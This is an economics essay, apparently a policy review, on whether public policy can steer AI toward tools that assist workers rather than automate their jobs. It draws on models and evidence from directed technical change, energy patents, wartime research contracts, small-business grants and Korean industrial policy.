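But a government too weak to tax AI companies may also be too weak to tell them what to build. Supporters of steering would likely reply that wages, once a technology has raised them, don't need parliament's approval every year, whereas transfers are at risk in every budget. This is a reasonable point about how long the benefits last, but it doesn't explain how a weak government could steer the companies in the first place.

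Korinek also cites studies in which people who lost their jobs had worse health, withdrew from friends and had more family trouble, and their children did less well at school. Money would not make up for all of this. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that markets do not efficiently price the meaning and company people find in work, so firms give them too little weight. This is an argument for protecting good jobs, but it is weaker for jobs that people would happily leave if they had another income.

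### Automation aimed at high wages

In the example, B and C made workers poorer but the country richer. Companies sometimes choose technologies that make the whole country poorer, because the wages they pay are higher than the cost of labour to society.

Suppose a warehouse worker earns $30 an hour because her company shares some of its profits with staff, and her next-best job would pay $20. Economists call the extra $10 a rent. A robot that does the same work costs $25 an hour, so the company buys it and saves $5. The country now spends $25 an hour on a robot to free a worker whose labour is worth $20 elsewhere. The worker loses $10 and the company gains $5, so total income falls by $5 an hour, a loss that no tax can recover.

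Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated the size of this effect in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026. They divided American workers into about 500 groups by traits such as education, age and sex, and compared groups more and less exposed to automation between 1980 and 2016. Within exposed groups, the best-paid workers lost most and the pay gap narrowed, consistent with companies aiming automation at jobs with rents. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 52 percent of the growth in wage inequality between groups to automation, and about a fifth of that to the loss of rents. They calculated that the waste offset between 60 and 90 percent of automation's productivity gains.

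If that is right, much of the automation of those decades brought little overall benefit. The estimate assumes that the extra pay was a rent. Where it rewarded skill or effort that surveys do not record, the companies were saving a real cost and the waste was smaller. The period also ends before generative AI, and nobody has shown that companies choose AI tools in the same way.

Korinek and Stiglitz describe a related motive. A firm can organise production around specialists, who are more productive but hard to replace, or around interchangeable workers. Specialists can hold out for higher pay, so the firm chooses interchangeable workers to weaken its employees' bargaining position, even though they are less productive. Acemoglu and colleagues add that managers in conflict with a union may automate to depend less on its members, while AI that made those workers more essential would strengthen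 the union.

This is the best documented of the failures in this section, and it has a fairly specific remedy, which is to discourage companies from automating jobs that pay well above the going rate. But the remedy would not necessarily produce new tasks, and it would not mainly help the poor, since workers with rents earn more than similar workers without them. A planner who cared most about low-paid workers, such as cleaners and couriers, might spend the money elsewhere.

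### Path dependence and the belief in human-level AI

Acemoglu and colleagues give path dependence as another reason for developers to neglect pro-worker AI. The leading AI companies already have engineers, sales staff and customers for automation software, so another automation product costs them less than a new kind of tool that needs years of investment. Start-ups face the same pressure because they build on the big companies' models and often hope to sell their technology to those companies.

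Path dependence alone does not prove that the direction is wrong, since an industry can also get stuck on the better path. Showing that it is wrong requires evidence that the neglected tools would have been worth more. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that no authoritative estimates exist of how much AI investment goes to automation, and call their view of companies' choices an "informal assessment". They also accept that developers may eventually notice unmet demand. The Chinese delivery platform, for example, copied its rival's voice feature without a subsidy.

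Acemoglu and colleagues think the other reason is a dominant ideology among AI researchers, which treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the highest goal. By AGI they mean machines that exceed all human capabilities. If companies expect AGI soon, they see little point in building tools for workers it would replace.

Whether this counts as a market failure depends on whether the belief is true. If it is, a company that skipped the worker's tool chose sensibly, although workers still lose. If it is false, the company has passed up a profit that a rival can take, so the mistake can last only if most investors share the false belief or path dependence keeps the rival from catching up.

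### Whether officials can do better

Gans wants the same outcome as Acemoglu and colleagues, more equal incomes and a larger share for labour, but objects to how they argue for it. He wants economists to show first which price is wrong, and he finds that most of the policies they recommend do not clearly follow from a specific bias in AI development.

The warehouse example answers part of Gans's objection. A wage that includes a rent is a wrong price in his sense, because it overstates what the country would save if the company replaced the worker. Korinek and Stiglitz answer another part. Their planner steers even when every price is right, because prices don't reflect need. Gans is still right about the list. The rent argument supports a measure against automating well-paid jobs, but loosening licensing rules and building up the government's own AI expertise need separate justifications.

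The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, and the economics writer Noah Smith raise a more basic difficulty. Planners lack the knowledge to steer well, and new jobs appear where nobody foresaw them. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves give good examples. Car mechanics, geneticists and television actors did not exist until other inventions made their work possible, so an official in 1900 could not have known to set up a fund for television actors.

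Korinek concedes that judging an invention's economic effects before it exists is difficult. He offers four signs that an innovation will help labour:

- the market for the product is large;
- the innovation works alongside people and does not replace them;
- wages make up a large share of the product's cost;
- customers buy much more of the product when it gets cheaper.

Even with these criteria, he had trouble classifying a technology that already existed. His policy memo lists Uber and Lyft among innovations that raise demand for labour. But in their 2020 draft, he and Stiglitz wrote that ride-hailing seems to have lowered drivers' pay, because it let each driver carry more passengers and demand for rides grew too slowly to offset this. Since a leading advocate of steering reached both conclusions about the same apps, grants officers will make mistakes about tools that do not exist yet.

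Advocates can reply that public agencies fund a significant part of AI research and have to choose between projects, so considering the effect on workers adds a criterion to a choice they already make. Korinek also suggests leaving some of the judgement to inventors and to works councils, which know their own workplaces. And the automation example implies that an official who holds back slightly too much automation does little harm.

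None of this helps an official who backs the wrong product altogether. The knowledge objection is therefore strong against plans to pick future occupations or particular tools, and weaker against broad measures that change the cost of replacing people and let companies work out the rest. It is also weaker in sectors such as health care, where the government pays many of the bills and can see what patients lack.

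### As labour loses value

Korinek and Stiglitz's most important result for AI applies when technology makes human work less valuable, which they represent with a number for the value of labour that falls from one to zero. In the 2026 version, they conclude that as this number falls, the benefit of steering rises at first, then declines beyond a critical point, and that policy should shift toward redistribution.

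As workers become poorer, the government has to transfer more money to them, and each additional dollar of tax wastes more than the last, so raising workers' own earnings becomes more valuable. But steering works through wages, so it adds less to earnings as wages fall. A tool that raises pay by a tenth adds $6,000 to a salary of $60,000 but only $600 to a salary of $6,000. When labour is worth nothing, no tool can raise its pay. The theorem places the point where steering starts to become less valuable somewhere between the two extremes, but does not establish how near the economy is to it.

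The earlier example supports the same conclusion. Suppose AI tripled the country's income from 100 to 300 while workers' earnings fell from 60 to 20. Workers would lose 40 and owners would gain 240. The government could then tax the owners' gains and fully compensate the workers, even if four-fifths of the money were lost in the transfer. The more AI adds to output, the more waste a country can afford when it redistributes the gains.

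After the turning point, a planner would still steer technology, but toward human well-being rather than labour productivity. In their 2025 version, Korinek and Stiglitz consider people who enjoy some work for its own sake and would keep doing it even at a wage of zero. A planner would want technology that made their work more satisfying.

The case for steering depends on how long human labour will remain valuable. Acemoglu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that they were "skeptical that AGI is anywhere close to imminent". They argued that AI is usually better as a collaborator than as a replacement, because it must be nearly flawless to work automatically but not to collaborate.

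AI's record makes that confidence hard to defend. AI agents can complete a day's programming with little supervision. They make mistakes, but a company can test code before using it, so they can still replace hours of skilled work.

Economists are also now responding to forecasts that advanced AI will arrive sooner. In their 2020 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz cited technologists who expected AI to reach human-level intelligence within several decades. By 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues were arguing against people who expected AGI within a few years.

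The turning point in Korinek and Stiglitz's model depends on the market value of human work, so we could not date it even if we knew when AGI would arrive. Human work could keep its value for some time after AI passes every test of reasoning, because companies need time to reorganise around a new technology, and nurses and electricians do physical work that a language model cannot.

A government therefore cannot rely on any one estimate of how long labour will keep its value. A programme that needs eight years to put new tools in clinics may bring large benefits if labour keeps its value for decades, but hardly any if most paid work loses its value by the early 2030s. Measures that take effect within a year or two, such as changing what public insurers pay for, are less exposed to this risk.

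In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek recommends steering AI now to buy time while building ways to share income that does not come from work. He suggests a small universal income that would grow with non-labour income, or public stakes in AI companies. His model leaves out a drawback of waiting. Workers can press for such arrangements while employers still need them, but striking would give them no leverage if their labour were worth nothing.

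## Whether policy can change a technology's direction

Korinek advises steering AI now, which assumes that governments can change what developers build. Some people in the AI industry deny this. If they are right, governments should put their effort into redistribution, whether or not steering is desirable.

### The argument that the future is fixed

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and societies can only adapt. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend a version of it for AI. They founded Mechanize, a start-up whose announcement, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *You Better Mechanize*, promised training data and simulated workplaces that would "enable the full automation of the economy". They therefore have a commercial interest in the conclusion, though that does not make it wrong. They believe that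 humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it decides, for these reasons:

- Each invention depends on earlier ones, which largely fixes the order.
- Inventions appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once.
- Societies that have never met arrive at similar technologies.
- Governments can hold back a technology only if something else does the job about as well for about the same price.
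- AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them, and a country that refuses it will fall far behind.

The techniques available at a given time limit what people can build, but they don't determine which of the possible things people choose to build. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, for example, and the same skill also made microscopes possible.

Different people have sometimes invented the same technology at nearly the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same method of smelting aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

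These cases are good evidence that stopping one inventor achieves little once an invention is possible and profitable. But Hall and Héroult had the same incentive as well as the same knowledge, since cheap aluminium would sell in both countries. If the same incentives lead separate inventors to the same product, different incentives might lead them to a different one. The historical record also contains only what people did invent, so it cannot show what else they could have invented. GPT-4 may have arrived as soon as computers were powerful enough, but developers could use such a model to build either the automatic scan reader or the nurse's guide.

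The comparison between societies has a similar weakness, because it relies on broad categories and steering a technology concerns finer differences. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated farms, street grids, currency and standing armies. But Mesoamericans, who put wheels on small figurines, did not build carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. In a modern example, MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the success of electric refrigerators over gas ones to the power industry's influence on consumers.

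Barnett and colleagues' rule about substitutes explains why the United States could nearly abandon nuclear power, since coal and gas also produce electricity, while many countries built nuclear weapons, which have no equivalent. They accept that human cloning looks like a real exception, but think one generation is too short a test because cloning would take decades to bring any advantage. Their other cases were all attempts to stop something from spreading: Catholic monarchies' censorship of the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting machinery, and American controls on encryption in the 1990s. A government that pays for the nurse's guide does not have to stop anything. By their rule, steering should be possible wherever a tool that assists people is nearly as good and as cheap as one that replaces them.

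Barnett and colleagues expect AI to assist workers only until it can do the whole job. In their example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in each room, whereas a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

Suppose a hotel can have a room cleaned for $10 by a person with good equipment or for $8 by a robot. A tax of $3 per robot-cleaned room would reverse the hotel's choice. If the robot's cost falls to $1, the tax would have to exceed $9, and the hotel would have a strong reason to fight it. Barnett and colleagues are wrong to treat economic incentives as beyond a government's control, but right that a wide enough cost gap will overwhelm most policies. Aragao's *Review of "Power and Progress"* makes a similar objection to Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that technology has no "preordained direction", arguing that some technologies are much harder on workers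 than others and that it is often possible to predict from market forces which ones companies will adopt.

Barnett and colleagues also count a delay as a failure, because the automated economy arrives anyway. Korinek sees delay as part of the purpose, because he wants time to build other sources of income.

### Would a country that steers fall behind?

Barnett and colleagues' argument about competition concerns countries that choose not to adopt AI. A country that steers AI still adopts it, so its loss is the difference between the AI it gets and the AI it would have had without steering.

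Steering may reduce output only slightly. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, a modest limit on automation reduced it by only 2 percent. A country could absorb a single loss of that size, but if steering cut its annual growth from 3 percent to 2 percent, its economy would be about 18 percent smaller after 20 years than without steering. Barnett and colleagues raise a similar concern, since they expect full automation to speed up invention. If they are right, a government would lose most by restricting AI that does research, and much less by favouring the nurse's guide in its clinics.

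The comparison with nuclear weapons fits military AI best, because better clinics cannot make up for weaker weapons. The argument hardly applies to schools, care or most office work, where choosing a slightly more expensive tool does not put a country's security at risk.

Imports are a more practical problem. If a government pays its own developers to build the nurse's guide, its hospitals may still buy an automatic reader from abroad. A policy that applies to buyers also affects foreign developers. For example, a rise in American fuel prices changes what Toyota's American customers want, wherever Toyota does its research. A country's influence over developers therefore depends on how much its people buy as well as on whether developers are based there, which favours large markets. A small country has little influence over what the big AI companies train, but it can still choose what its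 own hospitals use.

### How prices and market size affect invention

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks proposed that when an input to production becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. If wages rise, for example, a company has more reason to look for labour-saving machines.

Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, turned this idea into a model in which research firms choose what kind of machine to invent. Some machines help skilled workers and others help unskilled workers. Each inventor gets a patent and sells the machine to everyone in the group that can use it. In the notation of his lecture course, *14.452 Economic Growth* (2024), the inventor compares the values of the two patents:

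V_H / V_L = (p_H / p_L)^(1/β) × (H / L)

V_H and V_L are the values of a patent on a machine for skilled workers and one for unskilled workers. H and L are the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, and p_H and p_L are the prices of the goods they make. Workers receive a share β of the income from those goods. Because β is less than one, the exponent 1/β is greater than one. A higher price for the goods also leads their producers to buy more machines, so the patent's value rises more than in proportion to the price.

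The price term is the price effect. Goods made by a scarce group are expensive, which makes it profitable to invent tools for that group. The other term, H/L, is the market-size effect. A machine that a million people can use will sell more copies than one that only a thousand can use.

These effects work in opposite directions. If the number of skilled workers doubles, their machines have twice as many potential buyers, but the goods those workers make become cheaper. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily companies can substitute between skilled and less skilled workers (the elasticity of substitution, σ). If σ is 2, the price term falls to about 0.7 of its old value, but the market doubles, so the relative value of inventing for skilled workers rises by about 40 percent. If σ is one half, the price term falls to a quarter of its old value, and the relative value halves.

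In that second case, inventors turn to machines that unskilled workers use. Skilled workers still benefit, just as better machines raised wages in Korinek and Stiglitz's model when firms could not easily replace workers. In Acemoglu's model, new technology therefore always shifts relative demand toward the group that has grown. He uses this result to interpret the nineteenth century, when unskilled workers were becoming more numerous and interchangeable parts replaced skilled artisans, and the twentieth, when the number of educated workers grew and technology increasingly favoured them.

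These interpretations came after the fact. The model also implies that a group's growth raises its relative wage in the long run only if σ exceeds 2, but Acemoglu notes that most estimates lie between 1.4 and 2.

In the model, an inventor compares the value of a patent with the cost of obtaining it. Policy could influence that comparison through taxes or subsidies that change prices, public purchasing that enlarges a market, or research funding that lowers the inventor's cost. A determinist could accept all this but argue that some inventions are so much easier or more valuable than others that realistic policies won't change which ones inventors pursue. The disagreement is therefore about how strongly inventors respond to these incentives.

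### Why a temporary push can have lasting effects

Inventors also build on earlier inventions. Suppose carmakers' engineers improve whichever technology they work on by 10 percent a year, and prefer to work on the more advanced one. Petrol cars score 200 on some measure of quality and electric cars score 100, so all the engineers work on petrol cars. The government then pays them enough to switch to electric cars. After eight years, electric cars score 214 and petrol cars still score 200. The subsidy can end because the engineers now prefer to work on electric cars.

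If the government stops after five years, the electric car has reached only 161, and the engineers return to petrol. If it waits five years before starting, the petrol car has reached 322, and the electric car needs thirteen years to overtake it. A short intervention can therefore have no lasting effect, and delay means the intervention must last longer.

In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous modeled how policy can shift research from dirty to clean energy. In their model, a temporary combination of carbon taxes and research subsidies is enough to redirect research permanently if customers can easily replace dirty energy with clean energy, but otherwise the policy has to continue. By the same argument, officials who push research toward a bad technology for long enough could lock it in too.

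### Evidence from energy prices and cars

Energy is a good test case because its prices have risen and fallen sharply and patent offices classify inventions in detail. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to study eleven technologies, including solar energy, heat pumps and fuel cells. Scientific progress, as well as high prices, may lead to inventions, so Popp estimated the usefulness of existing knowledge from how often later patents cited earlier ones, and controlled for it.

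Energy prices and existing knowledge both had a significant effect on these technologies' share of all patents. In the short run, a 10 percent rise in energy prices increased that share by about 0.6 percent. Popp assumed that inventors form their expectations gradually from past prices, which implies a long-run increase of about 3.5 percent, still a modest response. Because Popp used national totals, another event in the same years, such as a recession, could have affected both prices and patents.

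Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) dealt with this problem in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* by comparing car companies. They counted electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicle patents as clean and combustion engine patents as dirty. To exclude minor inventions, they kept only those that companies had patented in the United States, Europe and Japan, which left 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty patents.

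Hémous, who co-wrote the study, explains in *Green Innovation* (2024) that its method depends on carmakers selling in several countries. Oil costs much the same everywhere, but governments tax fuel differently, so a company that sells mainly in Germany faces different fuel prices from one that sells mainly in the United States. Aghion and colleagues estimated each company's exposure to each country's fuel prices from where it had patented between 1965 and 1985. For a company with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, they gave American prices a weight of two-thirds and German prices one-third, before adjusting for the size of each economy. They compared 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005.

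| Change | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price 10 percent higher | About 10 percent more | About 6 percent fewer |
| Fuel tax 10 percent higher | About 4 percent more | About 2 percent fewer |
| Company's own stock of clean patents 10 percent larger | About 3 percent more | No clear change |
| Company's own stock of dirty patents 10 percent larger | About 1 percent more | About 6 percent more |

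Higher fuel prices steered invention in the strict sense, increasing one kind and reducing the other. The response was larger than the one Popp found, partly because he included technologies that merely save energy. Aghion and colleagues found that fuel prices had no significant effect on patents for more efficient petrol and diesel engines, considered separately. *Fueling the innovative process* (Crabb and Johnson, 2010) followed Popp's method for the American car industry and found an elasticity of around 0.4, or about 4 percent more patents for a 10 percent price rise.

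In simulations starting in 2005, Aghion and colleagues found that, at constant fuel prices, the stock of clean knowledge would not overtake dirty knowledge until well after 2030. A permanent 40 percent increase in fuel prices worldwide would bring the date forward to 2020. When they removed the influence of earlier patents from the simulation, the same price increase had much less effect. Path dependence thus held clean cars back, but it also strengthened the effect of a successful push toward them.

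The estimates have weaknesses. They measure patents, and a company may patent an electric motor without ever selling a car that uses it. Neither government research subsidies nor emission rules had a clear effect on clean patents. Aghion and colleagues attribute the subsidy result to most of the money going to fuel efficiency. The main estimate for clean patents also depends on the statistical method. One alternative, which Aghion and colleagues think relies on an unsuitable assumption, gives a much smaller and very imprecise effect. Another gives a similar result for the full period but an effect close to zero when the analysis starts in 1991. The evidence for a fall in dirty patents is more consistent.

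Customers' values, as well as prices, can affect which technologies companies develop. *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* covers 8,562 companies in the car sector that patented in 42 countries between 1998 and 2012. Companies whose customers cared more about the environment were more likely to invent clean technology, especially where competition was strong. A government may therefore have some influence on a technology's direction without a tax, by persuading the public or letting buyers see what they are paying for.

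These studies show that policy can change a technology's direction, at least for cars, but they offer less guidance on steering AI. A fuel tax works because it raises the cost of driving a petrol car but not an electric one. No equivalent price affects only AI that replaces workers, and a tax on computing would also raise the cost of AI that assists them. The nearest equivalent is the cost of employing people relative to software, and by Hicks's logic, making labour more expensive encourages automation. Nobody has yet estimated for AI what Aghion and colleagues estimated for cars, partly because patent offices have no category for tools that assist workers.

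### The Collingridge dilemma and AI

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers have organised themselves around it, and change is slow and expensive. In the 1900s, for example, a British royal commission on motor cars thought their worst problem was dust from untarred roads. Nobody could then have planned for car-dependent suburbs, which later governments found very hard to undo.

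AI is at both stages. Only a few companies make the leading general models, and they use similar designs and have spent enormous sums on them. Aragao argues that the direction is no longer open, because investors worldwide have put trillions of dollars into infrastructure and businesses that assume the automation of office work. Some AI companies' stated aims also favor automation. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Mechanize's founders want to automate all such work.

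A company's stated aim is weak evidence of what it will sell, since the aim may be meant to attract investors or engineers, and the same companies sell assistants to nurses and programmers. How they train their AI may matter more. Mechanize's simulated workplaces are meant to let AI agents practise whole jobs. An agent that practises only tasks it can finish alone will probably be better at working alone than at working with a nurse. Practice with a human partner is slower and costs more, because somebody has to pay the partner. This gives even developers with no preference for autonomy a reason to favour it, which public money could change.

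General models are also easier to influence in one respect, because few companies make them and a change at one developer reaches everyone who builds on its model. But officials would have to persuade or compel some of the richest companies in the world, and a country without such companies may have no way to do so.

Applications are at an earlier stage. Thousands of companies build them, as IPPR's count of British firms suggests, and a start-up can redesign a product in weeks. These companies resemble the car companies in Aghion and colleagues' study because many sellers respond to what customers in different markets will pay for. Steering is therefore more likely to work here, though a better general model can make an application obsolete before the policy has any effect. It is also hard to know in advance which applications will be beneficial. The patent examiners' search tool could help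 or harm them depending on how many hours their office allows, and nobody could have learned that by inspecting the software.

Collingridge responded to the dilemma by favouring decisions that are easy to correct. Software is easier to change than a road network, but the organisations that use it may not be. A hospital that buys the automatic scan reader on a two-year contract and keeps training radiologists can reverse its decision. If it closes the training programme and later changes course, it will have to wait most of a decade for new radiologists.

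## Public research funding and computing power

Government research subsidies had no clear effect on carmakers' clean patents, apparently because most of the money went to fuel efficiency. So a government can spend a lot on research without changing the direction of innovation. The effect depends on which projects it funds, who gets the money, and on what terms.

### Work that companies leave undone

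A company pays for research when it expects to earn more from the results than it spends. Suppose a start-up could spend $5 million studying which mistakes nurses make when they use ultrasound. It would earn $3 million from the results, and rivals who read them would gain another $10 million, which economists call a positive externality. The study is worth doing, but the start-up would lose $2 million on it. A grant of slightly more than $2 million would make the study profitable for the start-up.

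In other cases, two investments are each profitable only if both are made. A developer won't build software that guides nurses through ultrasound examinations unless rural clinics own scanners, and the clinics won't buy scanners until the software exists. Juhász and colleagues point out that a government may not need to spend anything to solve this problem. It can bring the two sides together, or it can guarantee both investments against loss, and it never has to pay out on the guarantee if both go ahead.

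Young companies also find it hard to raise money. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, notes that investors struggle to assess new energy technologies and that start-ups often have no collateral for a loan. But a grant may just replace money the company would have spent anyway, which economists call crowding out.

### Wartime research contracts

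The United States made its largest sudden investment in research during the Second World War. Before the war, the federal government paid for little research outside agriculture, and many academics disliked the idea of federal funding because they feared it would threaten scientific freedom. From 1940 to 1945 the Office of Scientific Research and Development, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. The work included radar, mass-produced penicillin, rockets and early computing. At the peak, government-funded research led to nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war.

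In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected the records of all these contracts and the resulting patents. They compared clusters, each one technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the main radar laboratory. They measured government funding of each cluster by the share of its 1940s patents that came from the contracts.

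Before the war, patenting in the clusters that later got the most money had moved in parallel with patenting elsewhere. By 1970, those clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters that had received none. In Middlesex, electronics patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell back, and by 1960 were at ten times the prewar level.

The growth lasted long after the contracts ended because other companies moved to these places, new ones started there, and inventors learned from their neighbours. Some of the scientists whom the war laboratories had attracted from all over the country also stayed. The growth did not come from wartime inventors following up their own work or depend on later federal money. Path dependence worked through people here, as well as through the stock of knowledge that gave petrol cars their lead.

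The contracts also seem to have shifted American invention toward electronics and communications. After the war, American patenting in the funded technologies grew faster than foreign patenting in the same fields. This national evidence is weaker than the comparison between counties, because many other things changed at once. Much of the foreign competition was in countries the war had wrecked, so some of the gap would probably have appeared without the contracts.

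Juhász and colleagues also report that the 5 percent of clusters that were already the most inventive in 1930 account for the entire long-run effect, which is a warning for anyone who hopes to build a new research centre in a poor region. Soviet science towns are a partial counterexample. The state built some of them from scratch in thinly populated areas, and a study found gains in innovation, productivity and wages that in many cases last to this day.

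The wartime contracts also started a continuing argument about what conditions to attach to public research money. Many let companies keep the patents. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia objected that this made publicly funded knowledge private property, and that the money went to big business and a few universities. In 1944 he proposed a National Science Foundation that would steer research toward specific social and economic problems, spread its grants across the country and keep the patents in public hands. Bush mainly wanted more research, with scientists choosing the topics and the best institutions doing the work. The foundation that Congress set up in 1950 was much closer to Bush's plan, though its budget was small.

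### Grants to small companies

SBIR, the American programme that gives research grants to small companies, offers a cleaner test. Energy Department officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win. Each competition had on average 11 applicants and fewer than two winners. The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser should be similar, so a later difference between them is probably due to the grant. Howell used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study more than 4,500 companies that sought grants for energy efficiency, renewable energy or fossil fuels between 1995 and 2013.

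| Outcome | First grant, up to $150,000 | Second grant, up to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by later citations | About 250 percent more | About 100 percent more, but not significant once earlier winners are included |
| Employees | About 19 percent more | No significant effect |
| Revenue | About 15 percent more | No significant effect |
| Average wages | About 11 percent higher | No significant effect |

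Howell (2017) found in *Financing Innovation* that the first grant also roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital. The grant helped young and small companies most, and its effect on patents fell by a fifth with each earlier award a company had won. The figures for the second grant are less reliable because too few companies applied to each competition for Howell to compare near-identical winners and losers.

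The larger grant may have done so little because its rules turned away some of the most promising companies. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER overview of her research, Howell explains that almost 40 percent of first-grant winners never applied for the second, and that companies that had raised venture capital were overrepresented among them. The rules, which officials had meant as safeguards, required applicants to keep the same business strategy and barred companies more than half owned by investors.

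All of this evidence concerns the amount of innovation. Howell could not see which technologies the patents covered, and she compared companies only within the same competition. Officials had already set the direction of research when they wrote the competition topics. One competition asked for solar-powered water desalination and another for better recovery from tar sands, and a successful company in either would look the same in her results.

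How narrowly officials define those topics also affects the results. The US Air Force used to hold competitions on very specific topics, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. After 2018 it added open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Howell and three colleagues found that winning an open award made a company more likely to raise venture capital and the military more likely to adopt its technology. It also led the company to produce more patents, and more original ones. Winning a conventional award had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes. Open awards did better partly because the open competitions attracted newer companies, but they also did better among companies that applied to both kinds.

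A health ministry that wants AI for nurses might therefore do better to set a goal, such as letting rural clinics carry out more examinations, and accept any proposal that serves it than to specify the software. The Air Force, however, is itself the customer and soon learns whether a product is useful. Nobody buys "higher demand for nurses' expertise", so a ministry with that goal would have to measure the results itself, or companies would shift toward whatever sells.

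Governments can also avoid picking losers by leaving the choice of projects entirely to private investors. Most American states give tax credits to "angel" investors, individuals who put their own money into start-ups. Howell and her colleagues found that these credits raised the number of such investments by about 18 percent but did not seem to create more high-tech companies or jobs. Much of the money went to slow-growing companies or to deals that would have happened anyway.

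### Whether public research displaces private research

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) uses defence research to test for crowding out across whole countries. It covers industries in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, and companies in France. A simple comparison would mislead, because governments may give money to industries that were about to grow, so the paper uses predicted changes in defence research. Military budgets rise and fall largely for reasons unrelated to a particular industry's commercial prospects, so private research that follows such a change is more likely to be a response to it.

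One study found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research by 5 to 6 percent. If the government spends $100 million on research in an industry and companies spend $200 million, another $10 million of public money would bring in $10 to $12 million of private money. Productivity rose as well. Some of the benefit went abroad, because companies in the same industry in other countries also did more research. That is good for the world but gives each government a reason to spend less than would be best for everyone.

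The result implies that if a government moves research spending from one industry to another, some private research should follow. But the estimates don't measure which products companies develop within an industry, such as whether they build software that replaces radiologists or software that guides nurses.

Where the money comes from also changes what researchers do with their results. Howell and four co-authors linked records of everyone employed on grants at 22 American universities to tax, patent and publication data. When federal money for a researcher's field fell, the researcher was about half as likely to found a high-tech start-up but twice as likely to appear as an inventor on a patent. Researchers also published less, especially basic and highly cited work. This seems to be partly because companies replaced some of the lost federal money under contracts that gave them control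 of the results, whereas federal agencies usually claim no rights over what researchers discover.

### South Korea and economists' change of mind

South Korea made the best-known attempt to change what a whole economy produces. After US President Richard Nixon announced in 1969 that Asian allies could no longer count on direct American military help, South Korea needed its own weapons but had no arms industry. In 1973 its government began to promote six industries that could supply arms makers: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. It did this mainly through cheap loans, with interest rates averaging five percentage points below those on ordinary loans. The World Bank had earlier blocked a steel mill on the grounds that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel".

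*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) compared the targeted industries with other Korean manufacturers every year from 1967 to 1986. Output grew over 100 percent more in the targeted industries than in the others, and labour productivity was more than 15 percent higher. The targeted industries also became 10 percentage points more likely to have a comparative advantage in world markets. Industries that bought their products expanded too. Lane found no sign that the programme had deprived other industries of investment. The gains lasted after the policy ended in 1979, and some appeared only then.

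The programme also had drawbacks. Minho Kim, Munseob Lee and Yongseok Shin studied individual Korean factories and concluded that the drive would have been more successful without the rise in concentration and misallocation that came with it, according to VoxDev, a website that summarises development research. Juhász and colleagues call the Korean programme almost certainly exceptional. They cite a study of steel policies in many countries in which protecting steel hurt the exports of the industries that use it, at least in developing countries. President Park Chung-hee, who ran the drive, had also seized dictatorial powers in 1972, which most governments would not want to copy.

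Lane's study belongs to a body of work that has made many economists less hostile to industrial policy. Earlier studies had mostly found that the industries with the largest subsidies performed worst, and had concluded that subsidies didn't work. Juhász and colleagues show why this doesn't follow, using a small model of an industry's growth:

g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s)

The term A is the growth the industry could achieve if its companies captured all the benefits they create. The market failure θ, between zero and one, measures how much of that growth is lost because they don't. The subsidy s is the share of the failure that the government corrects, and φα(s) is the cost of correcting it, which rises at an increasing rate as the subsidy grows.

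Suppose A is 10 percent and a subsidy of s costs 5s². A government that cares only about growth would then set s equal to θ, the size of the failure. In an industry with a mild failure of 0.2, a subsidy of 0.2 raises growth from 8 to 8.2 percent. With a severe failure of 0.6, a subsidy of 0.6 raises growth from 4 to 5.8 percent. The heavily subsidised industry grows more slowly, even though both subsidies raised growth. A corrupt government that gave money to its friends would produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone is not enough to distinguish a good policy from a bad one.

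Newer studies examine cases where some places or industries received support for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Napoleon's blockade of British trade, for example, protected cotton spinners in some parts of France more than in others, and the better protected regions kept their lead after the blockade ended. In Britain, subsidies to distressed areas created jobs only at small companies and did not raise productivity. Most of the newer studies find that governments shifted activity the way they wanted.

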